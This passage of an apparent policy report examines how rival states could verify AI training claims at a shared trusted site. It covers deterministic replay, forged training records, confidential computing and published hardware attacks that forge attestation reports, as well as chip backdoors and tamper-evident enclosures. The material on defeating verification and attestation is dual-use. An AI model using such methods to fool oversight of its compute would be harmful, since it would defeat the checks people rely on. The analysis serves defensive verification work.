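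The site may not be able to use the same chips as the prover, especially if one party does not trust them. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on ordinary processors and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips. It matched the intermediate results of a small language model exactly. Re-running 3,200 typical requests a day from a much larger model would take the raw power of about three current server processors, or at least 30 with the extra work of imitation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents software that gives identical results for one major type of model layer across three generations of NVIDIA chips. Whole-number arithmetic avoids rounding differences because adding whole numbers involves no rounding. With this method, *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an Apple laptop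 chip and an AMD server processor produced the same output hash, and that six machines working together produced the same hash as one.

Training is harder to replay because it involves additional calculations, some of which use the unordered additions that Cankaya identified, and because a large run combines results from thousands of chips. Donaghy and colleagues fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of random numbers, so anyone can replay any step of their training run on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple chip or an ordinary processor and get the same bits. One machine can replay the whole cluster's work by processing each chip's share in turn and adding the results in the original order. This is particularly useful for a trusted site, which will have far fewer chips than the data centers it checks.

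On 48 chips, training ran about five times slower than with standard software, and on eight it ran almost seven times slower. To limit the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit whole numbers for much of the arithmetic, and the model was noticeably worse at predicting text than a version trained in the usual format. The model has only 1.6 billion weights, so the method has yet to be shown to work on models hundreds of times larger. Part of the software is also proprietary, which a suspicious state would probably not accept.

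Most of this overhead comes from matching results across different kinds of chips. Repeating training on the same kind of chip is much easier, and Baker and colleagues note that Google trained its first Gemini model on fully deterministic infrastructure. A site built soon would therefore do best to use the same type of chip as the prover, but the parties would then have to find a way to trust those chips.

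### Forged records that reproduce

An exact match shows that the recorded work produces the recorded result, but not that the prover's chips ever did that work. In the simplest forgery, the prover claims that training started from weights almost identical to those of the finished model. Choi and colleagues therefore require a record to be faithful and also unique, meaning that the prover cannot feasibly construct a second valid record for the same model.

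A forger could choose convenient starting weights, or design batches of data that push the weights toward a chosen target. Choi and colleagues prevent both by calculating the random seed s from the training data itself:

s = H(H(d_1) ∘ H(d_2) ∘ … ∘ H(d_a) ∘ s_rand)

H is a hash function, d_1 to d_a are the pieces of training data, ∘ joins values end to end, and s_rand is a 32-bit number chosen by the prover. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order of the data. To design a harmful batch, a forger has to know the weights at the point where training reaches it. But changing the batch changes the seed, which changes the data order and the weights throughout training. The prover can still try about four billion values of s_rand, but that is far too few to find a useful order by chance. The parties could remove that choice by having the verifier supply s_rand after the prover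 has committed to the data.

Random sampling is weak against a forgery called gluing, in which the prover joins the beginning of one training run to the end of another. Every segment is genuine except the one at the join. If there are 50,000 segments, a sample of 300 has a 0.6 percent chance of including it. The site therefore needs a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment.

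Choi and colleagues developed a test based on how models memorize. A model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than similar text it has never seen, and this advantage fades as training continues. At each checkpoint, the site can measure the advantage on a small sample of the data the prover says it used. If a forger has joined segments from different training runs, the checkpoints after the join show no advantage on data from the earlier segments. Checkpoints forged by averaging two real ones also fail the test. The effect was clearer in larger models, but the experiments covered only models with up to a billion weights, and the effect appears to weaken near the end of training.

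The test takes little compute compared with training, but not compared with the rest of the site's work. Choi and colleagues put the compute for their new tests at 1.3 percent of the original training when they sample 1 percent of the data. For the run of 5 × 10^26 operations, that is 6.5 × 10^24 operations, more than twice as many as re-running 300 of the longer segments. The tests would occupy the 1,000 chips for about 188 days. Sampling a tenth as much data would cut this to about 19 days, but the result would be noisier. These tests may therefore determine how many chips the site needs.

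The site can't use memorization to find extra data that the prover leaves out of its record, because it doesn't know what to look for. Re-running the affected segment does reveal the data. In experiments on a model with 124 million weights, adding 5 percent of undeclared computer code to a segment produced a detectable difference. Random checks will probably catch a prover that adds data throughout a run, and a large addition in one place causes a visible jump in the weights. But Choi and colleagues concede that a modest amount of data in a few segments would escape detection. That matters if an agreement bans a small but dangerous set of documents.

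A forger could also replace a banned document with another that has the same effect on the weights. *zkUnlearner* (2025) finds that random batches can't prevent this and proposes an extra check for suspiciously similar data. This weakness matters more for privacy claims than for a treaty, since a close substitute for banned material would often be banned too.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, leaves a larger gap because the training data doesn't exist in advance, so the prover can't fix its order with a hash. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* reports that Thinking Machines Lab has made this kind of training fully reproducible with a partner project. The site could therefore confirm that such a record is faithful, but not yet that it is unique. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the prover generates the data, but this method has yet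 to be developed.

The code can be false as well. A prover could submit a "training program" that simply copies finished weights out of a file labeled as data, and it would reproduce perfectly every time. Baker and colleagues propose accepting only code with the structure of normal training:

W_(i+1) = W_i + u(g_1, …, g_i), where g_i = ∇L(f_(W_i)(X_i))

Here f is the model, X_i the current batch, L the measure of error and g_i the resulting gradient. The site would run each part separately and calculate the gradients with its own trusted code. The update rule u would have to be too short to store a model, perhaps under 10,000 characters. Inspectors or an AI system could then concentrate on the code for f and L, where a trick would be easiest to hide.

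Nobody has proved that these checks stop every forgery. Baker and colleagues note that monitoring the prover's chips would help, because making a convincing forgery takes computing power that the prover would also have to explain. Monitoring would partly restore Jia and colleagues' assumption that a forger wants to use less computing power than real training takes.

### When a re-run does not match

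A mismatch may come from a fault at the site, a fault in the original run, a mistake in the record or a deliberate lie. The site should first repeat the calculation on different chips. If the second result matches the record, the problem was at the site, and the entry can pass.

If a fault corrupted the original run, every repeat will produce the correct result and still disagree with the record. Baker and colleagues cite studies that found about one to 30 random memory errors per billion device-hours. The run in the example takes about 350 million chip-hours, so at the higher rate it would contain about ten errors. If each affects a different segment, a sample of 300 segments has about a 6 percent chance of including one of them. Four such audits a year would have roughly a 22 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm that repetition can't remove. The studies covered only memory,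 so the rate for complete AI systems may be higher.

Hashes of every training step make these errors easier to explain. The site can find the first step at which its result differs from the record, then check whether the later steps follow correctly from the altered value. A single wrong bit followed by correct training looks like an accident. But a prover could disguise a small deliberate change as this kind of accident, so the parties should limit how many such explanations they accept.

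If the cause remains unclear, the parties follow their agreed procedure for disputed failures. Baker and colleagues recommend first asking for clarification, perhaps through a standing commission of experts like those used in arms control. The verifier could then check more entries from the same data center or project. If that doesn't resolve the dispute, the site could release more detailed results, and the prover's own staff could examine the record before any foreign inspector does. Letting the verifier read the code would be a last resort. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the prover switch off some of its chips during the investigation.

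The parties also need a false-alarm budget, which sets how many unexplained mismatches they will tolerate before they escalate. Tolerating mismatches makes cheating easier. If 1 percent of the entries are false, 300 checks have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, but only an 80 percent chance of finding two or more. A verifier that ignores one mismatch per audit would have to check 473 entries to get back to 95 percent, which takes about 58 percent more computing. It may take less computing for the prover to repeat parts of its own work before committing to them, so that it finds most of the accidental errors itself.

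## Using today's chips with confidential computing

Confidential computing is the quickest way to equip a trusted site, because cloud companies already sell it. The processor encrypts a customer's memory to hide it from the machine's operator, and signs a statement of which software it is running, a procedure called attestation. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the technology as separating the roles of running a chip, securing it and controlling the data. At a trusted site, both states would be customers, since the prover brings its weights and the verifier brings its secret tests, and both would rely on the manufacturer to secure the chip. If these protections could withstand attacks by a hostile state, the two sides would no longer have to agree on who operates the machines.

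### From power-on to a signed verdict

Before any secret enters, both sides approve the program that will re-run the workload, apply the tests and produce the verdict. Each side compiles the program from the same source code and checks that it gets an identical file. Otherwise, the site could load something other than the code they read. Fully repeatable builds are not yet the norm, as Gloria Z notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (2026), a post from a MIRI fellowship.

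The machine then starts up in stages, beginning with code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip. Each stage loads the next. Secure boot blocks any stage that lacks an approved signature, while measured boot records a hash of each stage before it runs. The chip keeps the record in a protected register, which it updates as follows:

M_new = H(M_old ∘ H(next stage))

As before, H stands for hashing and ∘ for joining end to end. Each new value depends on all the earlier ones, so software that loads later can't erase the trace of software that loaded before it. The final value, called the measurement, matches the value the two sides worked out in advance only if every recorded stage was the approved one.

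The approved program runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that never leaves the processor. The hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, can start and stop this one but can read its memory only in encrypted form. The AI chips need protection too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe chips with built-in support for confidential computing, which receive encrypted data, decrypt it only in their own private memory, and switch off debugging tools that could expose it.

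Each party now requests an attestation by sending a fresh random number. The processor returns a report containing the measurement, the firmware versions and the random number, whose presence shows that the report is not an old copy. The processor signs the report with a key derived from a secret inside the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. The AI chips produce their own reports in a similar way.

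The prover has already delivered its record in encrypted form, and its key server releases the decryption key only to a machine whose reports match. The verifier can release its secret tests in the same way. When the re-run ends, the program signs the verdict and the virtual machine shuts down, leaving only encrypted memory.

Signatures on the verdicts could leak more data than the leakage budget allows. AMD's attestation keys sign with ECDSA, which needs a new random number for every signature. A tampered chip could replace that number with a few hundred bits of stolen data, which an accomplice who knew the signing key could recover. At 10,000 signed verdicts a day, the site could leak millions of bits daily instead of the 10,000 bits in the verdicts themselves. The site should therefore check all signatures and attestation reports inside the building and release only the one-bit verdicts.

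A matching measurement can also give false assurance, because it covers only what its designers chose to include. A setting or startup option outside the measurement can change what approved code does. According to Gloria Z, an outside audit of WhatsApp's private AI system found that such gaps were a major source of vulnerabilities. The measurement also records the machine's state at launch, so it won't reveal an attacker who exploits a software flaw later.

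### Products for jobs that need many chips

Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines on server processors. NVIDIA added matching features to its AI chips with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). The later Blackwell generation also encrypts the fast links between AI chips in the same host computer.

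In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slowed a host with eight B200 chips. Both work for Confidential.ai, and they tested speed but not security. Running a language model was 1 to 3 percent slower with well-configured software, but 30 to 40 percent slower with some standard software. Training took 10 to 13 percent longer in the usual 16-bit format and 24 percent longer in an 8-bit format. At the 16-bit rate, the 87 days of re-runs in the earlier example would become about 97.

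That estimate assumes the overhead stays the same when a job spans several hosts, which Asad and Grunseid did not measure. The trillion-weight model in the same example takes up about 12 terabytes during training. Each B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so holding the model takes at least 66 chips, or nine hosts. Confidential mode blocks the direct transfers that AI chips in different hosts normally use. The data has to pass through both hosts' processors instead, over an encrypted path that carries about 10 gigabytes a second per chip. Re-running the largest training jobs could therefore be much slower than estimated from the single-host figures.

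NVIDIA's next product, the Vera Rubin NVL72, may ease this. It combines 72 AI chips in one rack, and StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) calls it the first platform with confidential computing across a whole rack. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it has entered production. Even if each chip had only as much memory as a B200, the rack could hold about 13 terabytes, so the example model would just fit.

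Google offers similar protection, with attestation and encryption between machines, on the sixth and later generations of its own AI chips. An outside review by NCC Group (2025) took 100 person-days and covered much of Google's private AI system, but not the AMD-based confidential computing platform.

Confidential mode may also interfere with exact replay. It disables precise timers on the AI chips because they could reveal secrets, but some software uses those timers to find the fastest routine for each calculation. It also blocks a hardware shortcut for sending data to several chips at once, so some routines need a substitute. A different routine may round its sums differently. The prover would therefore have to run its original work in the same mode, or record every routine it used so that the site could use the same ones.

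The manufacturers don't promise to stop every attack. Intel and AMD both exclude attacks that use equipment attached to a server's memory. AMD also excludes known side channels, such as a program's pattern of memory use, as it explains in its *TDXRay* response to research on Intel processors. Research built on these products inherits the same assumptions. *PAL*M* (2026), a scheme for attesting properties of AI models, assumes that the Intel and NVIDIA hardware works correctly and excludes attacks that only stop the machine. A trusted site can't ignore such attacks, because a missing verdict leaks information and could start a dispute between the two states.

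### The pilot evaluations

In 2024, OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested the approach with Anthropic and staff of the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They aimed to test a developer's model on an evaluator's questions without either side seeing the other's material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the setup. Each organization kept its material on its own server and provided a fake substitute, so that a researcher could write the test code without seeing the real material. Both organizations then reviewed and signed the code. A Microsoft cloud machine with an AMD processor and NVIDIA H100 technology received the two encrypted inputs, ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

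The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Moving the data, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. If each of 10,000 checks needed that much discussion, a single team would need about six months of continuous work. A trusted site would have to approve its test code once and reuse it, although the prover's training code would still vary between workloads.

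The pilot showed that two organizations could complete the procedure together, but it was a weak test of secrecy because neither side had anything secret at stake. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The researcher could see the model's full architecture, which a real prover would want to hide, and nobody reported trying to break into the machine. The pilot also didn't include training or a job spread across many chips. Trask and colleagues warn that a larger cluster could leak information through the timing of messages between chips.

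A second pilot, which Google DeepMind (2026) announced in August, used model weights and test questions that were actually secret. The evaluator AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers. OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 pilot had not achieved this.

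However, the machines were in Google's own cloud, and Google's physical control of them protected the Gemini weights from the evaluators whether or not the chip features worked. The evaluators had no physical control, so the secrecy of their questions depended on the chips and on Google's honesty. Between rival states, the party without physical control would be in the same position, with much more to lose.

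### Attacks that defeat the protection

In autumn 2025, university teams published three attacks on the encrypted memory of Intel and AMD servers, all using cheap equipment. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed one of them, Battering RAM, which KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government agency could carry out without leaving a trace. Another team's attack, WireTap, took under 45 minutes to obtain a key for forging attestation reports, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended this kind of attack to servers with the newer DDR5 memory. In May 2026, Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, demonstrated an attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that needs no special equipment.

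| Attack | Products | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | under €50 | access to protected memory |
| WireTap | Intel SGX (an older feature that protects single programs) with DDR4 memory | under $1,000 | forged Intel reports |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | under $1,000 | forged Intel reports, and secret keys from a program under AMD's protection |
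| MilanLaunchy and BadFuse | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | none, but requires control of the server's software | forged AMD reports for any firmware version |

Forged reports do more damage than a single theft of data. With a stolen key, an attacker can run any software on an unprotected computer and forge a report that the approved program is running on a secure one. Chuang and colleagues took their key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date, so a verifier checking the report would have seen nothing wrong.

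The attack also undermined NVIDIA's protection without breaking an NVIDIA chip. The researchers presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI work with no protection. If a site used this arrangement, the prover might release its weights to an exposed machine, or the verifier might accept a passing result from a program that never ran the test.

Earlier estimates put the equipment for such attacks at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less from secondhand parts. The lower price matters for companies and criminals, but a state trying to obtain a rival's best model would have paid the higher one.

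The manufacturers replied that they had never promised to stop these attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope and lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as affected. Intel (2025) said it would not issue an entry for the two earlier attacks in the public catalog of vulnerabilities. It noted that an optional setting on newer processors gives some extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, and advised customers to find out how well the machines they rely on are physically protected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no countermeasures to TEE.fail. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel indicated that it could not fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update.

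These replies are reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, whose provider has guards and little reason to attack its own servers. They also mean that the chips don't meet RAND's standard for protecting weights from the most capable states. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND strongly recommends confidential computing for this purpose, but requires that it include protection against physical attacks.

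### What guards and cameras leave open

If both states watch the room around the clock, nobody can attach equipment to a server's memory, which would stop the three memory attacks inside the building. Chuang and colleagues report that some operators now check where a server is, or accept only listed processors that they know to be in secure places. A trusted site could easily do both, since it has few machines and they never move.

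Guarding the room, however well, would not stop someone from stealing a chip's key before the chip arrives. A processor may spend weeks in factories, warehouses and trucks, and the WireTap attack took less than an hour. An attacker who had copied the key could wait until the site added that chip to its approved list. Whoever operated the server's software could then use the key to forge reports. Buying chips at random from ordinary stock would make this harder, but it wouldn't protect against the manufacturer.

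A thief can also use a stolen key far from the site. If the prover's key server accepts requests over a network, a thief who has copied the encrypted record could use the stolen key to forge a report, send it from another country, and receive the decryption key. To prevent this, the prover should keep its key server inside the site, with no outside connection.

The manufacturer's own keys are a bigger problem. Anyone who can use them to certify a new chip key can produce valid reports without a genuine chip. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of the technology to accept, and thinks states probably won't rely entirely on manufacturers based in one country. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. China would have to believe that the US government had never obtained their keys, by law or in secret, and it could not check this by inspecting the building.

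Software flaws also remain, as the attack by Shen and Qin on AMD's Milan chips shows. Each chip derives its signing keys from a root secret in a way that AMD designed to stop old, flawed firmware from producing the keys of newer versions. In 2021, AMD disclosed a flaw in the chip's permanent startup code, with few details, and released an update to address it. By January 2026, Shen and Qin had worked out how to exploit the flaw and had found a second weakness that exposed the root secret. With that secret, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, including ones that AMD has fixed.

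AMD answered that the second weakness needed no action, because exploiting it depended on a flaw the company had already disclosed. But AMD can't rewrite the permanent startup code in chips it has already sold. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so a new site could avoid it by using a later processor. Later chips may still have similar flaws known only to an intelligence agency, and their number is hard to estimate. Shen and Qin list several other recent attacks on AMD's protection, including two more from 2026 called Fabricked and StackWarp. AMD has released updates for flaws of this kind, but it can't fix flaws that it hasn't learned about.

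Firmware updates create a problem for two states because each update changes code that both approved, and neither can fully inspect the replacement. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's system, describes that system as proprietary, highly complex and hard to examine. If the states wait until they have reviewed an update, the site runs with a published flaw. If they install it immediately, they accept new code from a manufacturer that one of them may not trust.

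At an isolated site, unlike in a cloud, the two states can approve all the software on the host and cut its outside connections, so an attacker can't log in and look for a flaw. The most likely attack is then through the prover's own code, which the site has to run. Malicious training code could exploit a flaw to read the verifier's secret tests or change the verdict. Running the tests on a separate machine that receives only the finished weights would remove much of this risk without depending on the chip's protection.

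### A rule for when these features suffice

Confidential computing is enough if the party with the most to gain from breaking it cannot handle the machines before or during their use, cannot compel the manufacturer to help, and would lose more from being caught than the secret is worth.

A company and its national regulator can usually meet these conditions. If an independent cloud provider hosts the machines, the company can't tamper with them to fake a passing result. The regulator has little reason to steal a model, and the company could sue if it did. But if the machines are in the company's own data center, anyone there with $1,000 of equipment and the right skills might be able to forge the result. Moving the test to an independent host costs little and removes most of that risk.

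The August 2026 pilot comes close to passing even though Google hosted the machines, because a scandal would hurt Google far more than a set of test questions would help it. The same arrangement would be harder to defend if a failed test could stop Google from releasing a major product.

Rival states meet none of the rule's conditions. Each may be able to reach the chips somewhere between the factory and the site, at least one may have influence over the manufacturer, and a leading model could be worth more than any penalty for stealing it. They should still switch the features on, because the overhead is modest and encryption would stop a technician from simply copying the memory. But neither side should rely on these features when it calculates the leakage budget or decides how much to trust a verdict.

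## Building or checking chips that both sides can believe in

Confidential computing requires both states to rely on a manufacturer that at least one of them has reason to distrust. They could instead try to get chips that both trust, by examining existing ones or making new ones together. The main threat is a hardware backdoor, a hidden function added to a chip during design, manufacture or delivery. A backdoor can stay inactive until a trigger arrives, such as a particular sequence of numbers, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal it. Either party could deliver the trigger at a trusted site, the prover through its training data and the verifier through its secret tests.

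### Whose chips the site should use

If one state supplies the chips, the other has to worry that they will leak information when its own work is checked, and that they will wrongly pass the supplier's work when it checks that. China faces both risks with NVIDIA's chips, and the United States would face them with chips from Huawei, a Chinese company.

If the verifier supplies the chips, it has less reason to fear a false pass. But exact replay is easiest on the type of chip that the prover used, which the prover's country may have designed. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways for a verifier to check results from chips it doesn't trust.

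The prover could convert its code to run on the verifier's own chips, and the site could run some entries on both kinds of chip. If the results match exactly, no backdoor changed them. But different chips usually round differently, so the results will match only approximately unless the prover trained with special software such as Donaghy and colleagues'. If the match is only approximate, a backdoor could still have made small changes.

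The verifier could also model the prover's type of chip to calculate how long a job should take and how much power it should use, and then measure both. A chip that skipped the work and returned a stored answer would probably finish too early or use too little power.

A third method is emulation, in which software on a trusted machine imitates the other chip's functions. An expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that this would cost around 10,000 times as much as running the work normally, and warned that it would be practical only at very small scales. In the earlier example, re-running 300 segments of a large training run takes about $4 million of chip time. Emulating all of that work would cost about $41 billion, and emulating just one ten-thousandth of it would add about $4 million to the original bill. Cankaya's program for ordinary processors costs far less to run because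 it imitates only the way NVIDIA chips round their results.

The verifier can also limit what the untrusted chips do. Baker and colleagues suggest surrounding them with processors and network chips from a supply chain that the verifier trusts, and perhaps manufacturing a small batch of corrected chips to replace ones with known flaws. A site is small enough to make this practical, but correcting all the prover's chips would cost much more.

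These measures mainly protect the verifier. They do little to protect the prover from leaks, because a chip can calculate every result correctly while keeping a hidden copy of the data.

### Taking finished chips apart

Inspectors can look for a backdoor directly by taking a chip apart. They remove its layers one at a time, photograph each with a scanning electron microscope, and reconstruct the circuits from the images. Chip companies already use these techniques to investigate faults and patent disputes.

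The inspectors then check that the images match the layout the designer says it sent to the factory. They also check that the layout matches the netlist, which is the list of circuit elements and their connections, and contains nothing extra, and that the netlist matches the design description that engineers wrote. Baker and colleagues list comparing a scanned layout with the written design as an open research problem. Inspectors could re-run the software that turns the written design into a layout, but for a modern chip that can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores, and the software may produce a different layout each time.

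Even a perfect match shows only that the factory followed the design. If the designer works for a hostile state, the inspectors also have to search the design for backdoors. They have to read the chip's permanent startup code too, because malicious startup code could produce a false report about itself.

Some backdoors may not appear in ordinary images. Researchers have made working backdoors by changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, without adding a component or moving a wire. Baker and colleagues cite research suggesting that careful examination of selected areas may reveal even some backdoors that rely on analog effects, but inspectors would need to know which areas to select.

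Full inspection also destroys the chip, so the site has to judge the chips it uses by the ones inspectors destroyed. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers this unworkable for leading-edge chips. They contain tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and no known technique can image all of them without destroying the chip. There is also no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so a state could examine dozens of chips and still have no guarantee about the next one.

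The cost of checking chips by destroying some of them depends on how many chips an attacker needs to compromise. Suppose a site needs 1,000 working chips at $30,000 each, and inspectors choose which chips to destroy at random. If a tenth of the delivery has a backdoor that the inspectors can recognize, destroying 30 chips costs $900,000 and gives them about a 96 percent chance of finding it. If only one chip in a hundred has the backdoor, they need to destroy about 300 for a similar chance, which costs $9 million.

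If only one chip has the backdoor, the chance of finding it is the share of the delivery that the inspectors destroy. For a 95 percent chance, the site would have to buy 20,000 chips and destroy 19,000 of them. The destroyed chips would cost $570 million, and at up to 100 layers per chip, the inspectors might have to image 1.9 million layers. Baker and colleagues propose a faster method, which is to remove a different layer from each of many chips and image all the layers at once. This examines only one layer of each chip, so it works best against backdoors that all the chips share.

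Random inspection helps the verifier more than the prover. A cheating prover probably needs backdoors in many chips to rely on false passes, because it can't predict which chips will re-run its false entries. A thief may need a backdoor in only one of the 66 or more chips that hold a large model, since even a chip with a small part of the weights may handle enough of the calculation to reveal a valuable training method.

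*Verification for International AI Governance* says that inspectors can reliably image simpler chips, which have a single layer and much larger features, and cites a study of individual circuits in Intel's 1993 Pentium processor. A chip that simple would be too slow to re-run a modern AI workload, but it could still do small, critical jobs, such as comparing two hashes or releasing a one-bit verdict.

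### Designing and making a chip together

If the states can't check a finished chip, they could watch it being made, starting with a design that both have reviewed. Baker and colleagues recommend designs that are as simple as possible, open to everyone, and the same for all parties. One of their interviewees described a hardware security laboratory that does about 90 percent of its attack testing on open-source systems, because these are much easier to study and their makers are more willing to fix problems. *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes paying outsiders who find flaws, since the United States and China might miss some even when working together.

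An open design for a leading AI chip would require NVIDIA or a competitor to publish its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues note that much of this information has reportedly been stolen already, which could reduce the harm of publishing it, but that is unlikely to persuade a company. The design of a small security processor is much easier to publish because the processor doesn't need to compete on speed.

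Reviewers must also check that the factory makes the approved design. Inspectors from both states would follow the design from its final files, through the masks that print its patterns onto silicon, to the packaged chip. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing a mask normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, which means many employees would know. These controls help against a small group of criminals, but a government that controls the factory could order the employees to keep quiet. The other state's inspectors would therefore need access to the machines as well as the paperwork.

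Such access would expose trade secrets at the most advanced factories. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts strong resistance from companies such as TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of NVIDIA's chips, and from their governments. Older production lines, which both the United States and China have, involve fewer secrets. They also make chips with larger features, so inspectors can more easily check random samples after production.

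Jointly made AI chips would be slow. Suppose they were 100 times slower than H100s. Re-running 300 of the longer segments took 1,000 H100s about 87 days, so it would take 1,000 of the new chips nearly 24 years. With segments a tenth as long, it would still take more than two years. With 10,000 new chips, the site could finish the shorter segments in 87 days, not counting the tests for forged records, which need even more computing. The new chips would also have to reproduce the rounding of the prover's chips.

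A processor that only guards other chips avoids most of these problems, because it can be slow and doesn't need to imitate anything. It could be an FPGA, a chip with a regular grid of circuits that users configure after manufacture. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II* of a series on secure AI hardware that the regular structure may make physical changes easier to notice. The site could also load one of many equivalent configurations at random. Someone planting a backdoor in the factory wouldn't know which part of the grid would later hold a secret key, so many kinds of backdoor would be impractical.

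### A guard processor in a sealed enclosure

The most developed proposal of this kind is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first part of the same series, describes sealing one or more AI chips in an enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". Ideally, this processor sits between the AI chips and everything outside, so it can inspect, encrypt or block whatever passes. Its design would be open, and all parties would monitor its supply chain.

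With this arrangement, less of the equipment has to be trustworthy. The AI chip can still be a commercial product with a secret design from a distrusted manufacturer, as long as the guard controls every connection to it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take about 0.5 percent of an H100's computing power for its ordinary outside connections, about 3 percent for its fast links to other AI chips, and about 11 percent for all traffic to its memory. Dedicated encryption circuits could do this work instead.

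The proposal is meant mainly for chips in the prover's own data centers, where the guard has to determine what the chips are doing. Petrie and Aarne would like the guard to be able to repeat the work of one of the 192 processing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. Even if the whole chip were only as fast as an H100, one unit would do about 5 × 10^12 operations a second. A Pentium-era chip is far too slow to repeat that work, and a guard powerful enough to do it would itself be hard to inspect.

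At a trusted site, the guard could do much less. It would accept only code that both states had signed, hold the decryption keys, compare the final hash with the prover's record, and release one bit. Other machines could check the AI chips' arithmetic. The guard would need little computing power, so the states could choose a chip for it that is simple enough to examine.

The enclosure protects the equipment from tampering after the states close it. Petrie and Aarne describe walls that contain a fine conducting mesh, whose electrical properties change if someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect lasers, radiation, sudden temperature changes and attempts to cause errors by disturbing the voltage. When a sensor detects an attack, the enclosure erases its keys and data. A battery keeps the sensors working if someone cuts the power.

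For AI deployed around the world, the enclosure might also have to disable the chips permanently, for example by discharging a capacitor through them or igniting a reactive coating. A trusted site doesn't need this, because its owner has no use for a stolen chip without the data, but it does need a reliable signal that an enclosure has erased itself. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each device regularly report that it is intact, so that inspectors can investigate any device that stops. At the site, these reports should stay inside the building, because their timing could carry information.

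The mesh could also serve as a physical unclonable function, which derives a secret key from tiny manufacturing variations. The device recreates the key by measuring the mesh and never keeps it in storage, so damaging the mesh destroys the key. But the measurement can take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds, so the enclosure also needs active sensors.

Cooling makes the enclosure harder to secure, because air or liquid has to carry heat out without giving an attacker a way in. A B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the 66 chips that hold the example model during training could produce about 79 kilowatts. If an enclosure holds many chips, some will probably fail, and opening it for repairs weakens the protection. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the enclosure can stay closed.

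Enclosures like this already protect small devices that store cryptographic keys for banks and other institutions. Petrie and Aarne counted four products with the highest rating under the American standard for such devices, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although researchers broke an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost is hard to estimate. At a site that both states watch continuously, an attacker would also have to work unnoticed, which makes the enclosure a useful second barrier.

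The enclosure can't remove a backdoor that was already in a chip when the states sealed the chip inside. A correctly working guard stops such a chip from sending data through the wires, but the chip might still send data by varying its heat, radio emissions or power use.

### Software small enough to prove correct

The guard and the site's other processors also need software that both states can trust. Ordinary operating systems are too large. Linux has millions of lines of code, and people have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years, according to Baker and colleagues. Some hypervisors have only tens of thousands of lines. One expert they interviewed thought that a small open-source hypervisor such as KVM would suit even high-stakes uses after extensive auditing. A site also needs far fewer features than a general-purpose computer, so its engineers can leave out most drivers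 and all graphics.

For the most critical code, the states could require formal verification, a mathematical proof that the program always meets its specification. A computer checks each step of the proof, so neither state has to trust the person who wrote it. seL4, published in 2009, was the first industrial-strength operating system with such a proof. Few systems followed because the work takes a lot of expert labor and companies have little incentive to pay for it.

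In 2025, Baker and colleagues expected progress in AI to reduce the labor this takes. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check, so proving a small hypervisor correct should now take less human work. People still have to write the specification, though, and two states would have to agree on exactly what "releases nothing except the verdict" means. The proof also assumes that the processor follows its instructions correctly, so it can rule out whole classes of software flaws but not a hardware backdoor.

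### The cost of one site and the cost of a fleet

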